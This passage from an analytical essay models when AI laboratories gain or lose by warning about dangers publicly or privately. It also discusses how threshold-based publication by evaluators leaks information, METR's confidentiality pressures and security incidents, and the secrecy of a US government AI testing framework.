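These values also allow an outcome in which every laboratory stays silent, because each expects its rival to treat any warning as proof that the laboratory giving it is ahead. Ding considers this outcome fragile because a less advanced laboratory has less to lose by speaking first. A sensible rival would therefore assume that an unexpected warning came from a less advanced laboratory, and would not speed up.

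The effect of a warning on safety depends on why laboratories issue it. If a laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk even though some provoke the rival, because a laboratory that expected its warning to do more harm than good would keep quiet. Outside rewards can remove this protection by making it worthwhile to issue warnings that raise the risk.

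### Adding a confidential channel

Suppose laboratories can also warn defenders privately without the rival finding out. A private warning reaches fewer defenders, so it is worth 0.8 to the laboratory instead of 1. The table shows the results for 1,000 laboratories with proof of a danger, if preparation costs are spread evenly between 0 and 5.

| | Public warnings only | Public and private warnings |
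|---|---|---|
| Public warnings from the 600 advanced laboratories | 60 | 72 |
| Private warnings from advanced laboratories | none | 24 |
| Public warnings from the 400 others | 60 | 72 |
| Share of public warnings that make the rival speed up | 25% | 10% |

Advanced laboratories can now avoid a reaction by giving up 0.2 of the benefit. They also lose 0.2 on average by issuing a public warning when the chance of a reaction is 10%, so they use both channels. Less advanced laboratories lose only 0.1 on average by going public, so they all do. Defenders get 168 warnings instead of 120, and the rival speeds up about 14 times instead of 30.

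This works only if the private channel is fairly good, because no laboratory would use a private warning worth less than 0.5 here. Ding also assumes complete secrecy. If a rival can find out about private warnings, an advanced laboratory gains less by using them.

If a regulator made all 1,000 laboratories publish their proof, 60% of the warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would speed up after every warning. Defenders would also get far more warnings, and whether that benefit outweighs the rival's acceleration depends on how much harm each warning prevents.

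### Why publishing only large gaps fails

In Ding's model, a rival learns little from a laboratory's silence because most silent laboratories have no proof of danger to report. Readers can learn more from silence when an evaluator regularly measures a gap and publishes the result only when the gap is large, because those who know the rule can tell that any unpublished gap is small.

Suppose the gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months, and the evaluator publishes only results above six. Silence then implies an average gap of three months. If the evaluator lowered the threshold to three months, it would be silent less often, but each silence would be more alarming because it would imply an average gap of a month and a half. Raising the threshold to nine months would make silence less revealing, but the evaluator would then withhold three quarters of its results.

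The rule works better if readers don't know whether the evaluator has measured anything. If they think there is an even chance that it has, silence suggests an average gap of five months instead of three. CAISI's instruction to publish "as appropriate" creates some of this doubt. But if someone reveals that an unpublished result exists, that removes the doubt and suggests that the result was bad.

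An evaluator can avoid the problem with a fixed schedule, committing to a date before it knows the result and publishing whatever it finds. Readers then can't infer anything about the gap from silence between dates. The evaluator will sometimes have to report near-parity so that readers believe it when it reports a comfortable lead. The schedule should fix the topics as well as the date. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny notes that METR hadn't yet reached any conclusion on the subject. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but readers will wonder whether the answer would have been embarrassing.

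### What secrecy costs

An evaluator that holds confidential information from several developers is an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) uses six levels of confidentiality and restricts knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who discuss them only by codename. But in March, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. A successful theft could give one competitor information that everyone else still had to guess.

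Selective access also gives a company influence over those it briefs. METR acknowledged that criticizing Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. In the four-company report, METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It had also let companies withdraw silently, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. One reader commented that the evaluator depends on the relationship more than the company does.

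METR was fairly open about these pressures, but disclosing them doesn't let outsiders test a hidden claim. Six weeks before the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but stressed that she spoke only for herself, had objected to this kind of reliance on trust. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the study of how AI might escape human control is too immature for auditing in the usual sense, because companies don't make standardized claims that an outsider could verify and researchers have no settled way to measure the danger. METR therefore had to use judgement where a financial auditor could apply well-known rules, and other researchers can't learn from that judgement without seeing what went into it.

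A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary testing framework that would give US officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration would not release information about the framework.

Officials have good reason to hide some details, since developers could train on the test questions and rivals could learn from a company's unreleased results. But rivals would learn almost nothing about who is ahead from a description of what officials test for, who decides, and how a company can appeal. Those facts matter because the framework may be less voluntary than its name suggests. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used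 export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Without published rules, outsiders can't check whether the government treats competing companies alike. They also can't tell whether a late release means that a model failed a safety test, that officials were slow, or that the company wasn't ready. A competitor that suspects, perhaps wrongly, that the model has a dangerous new capability may speed up anyway.
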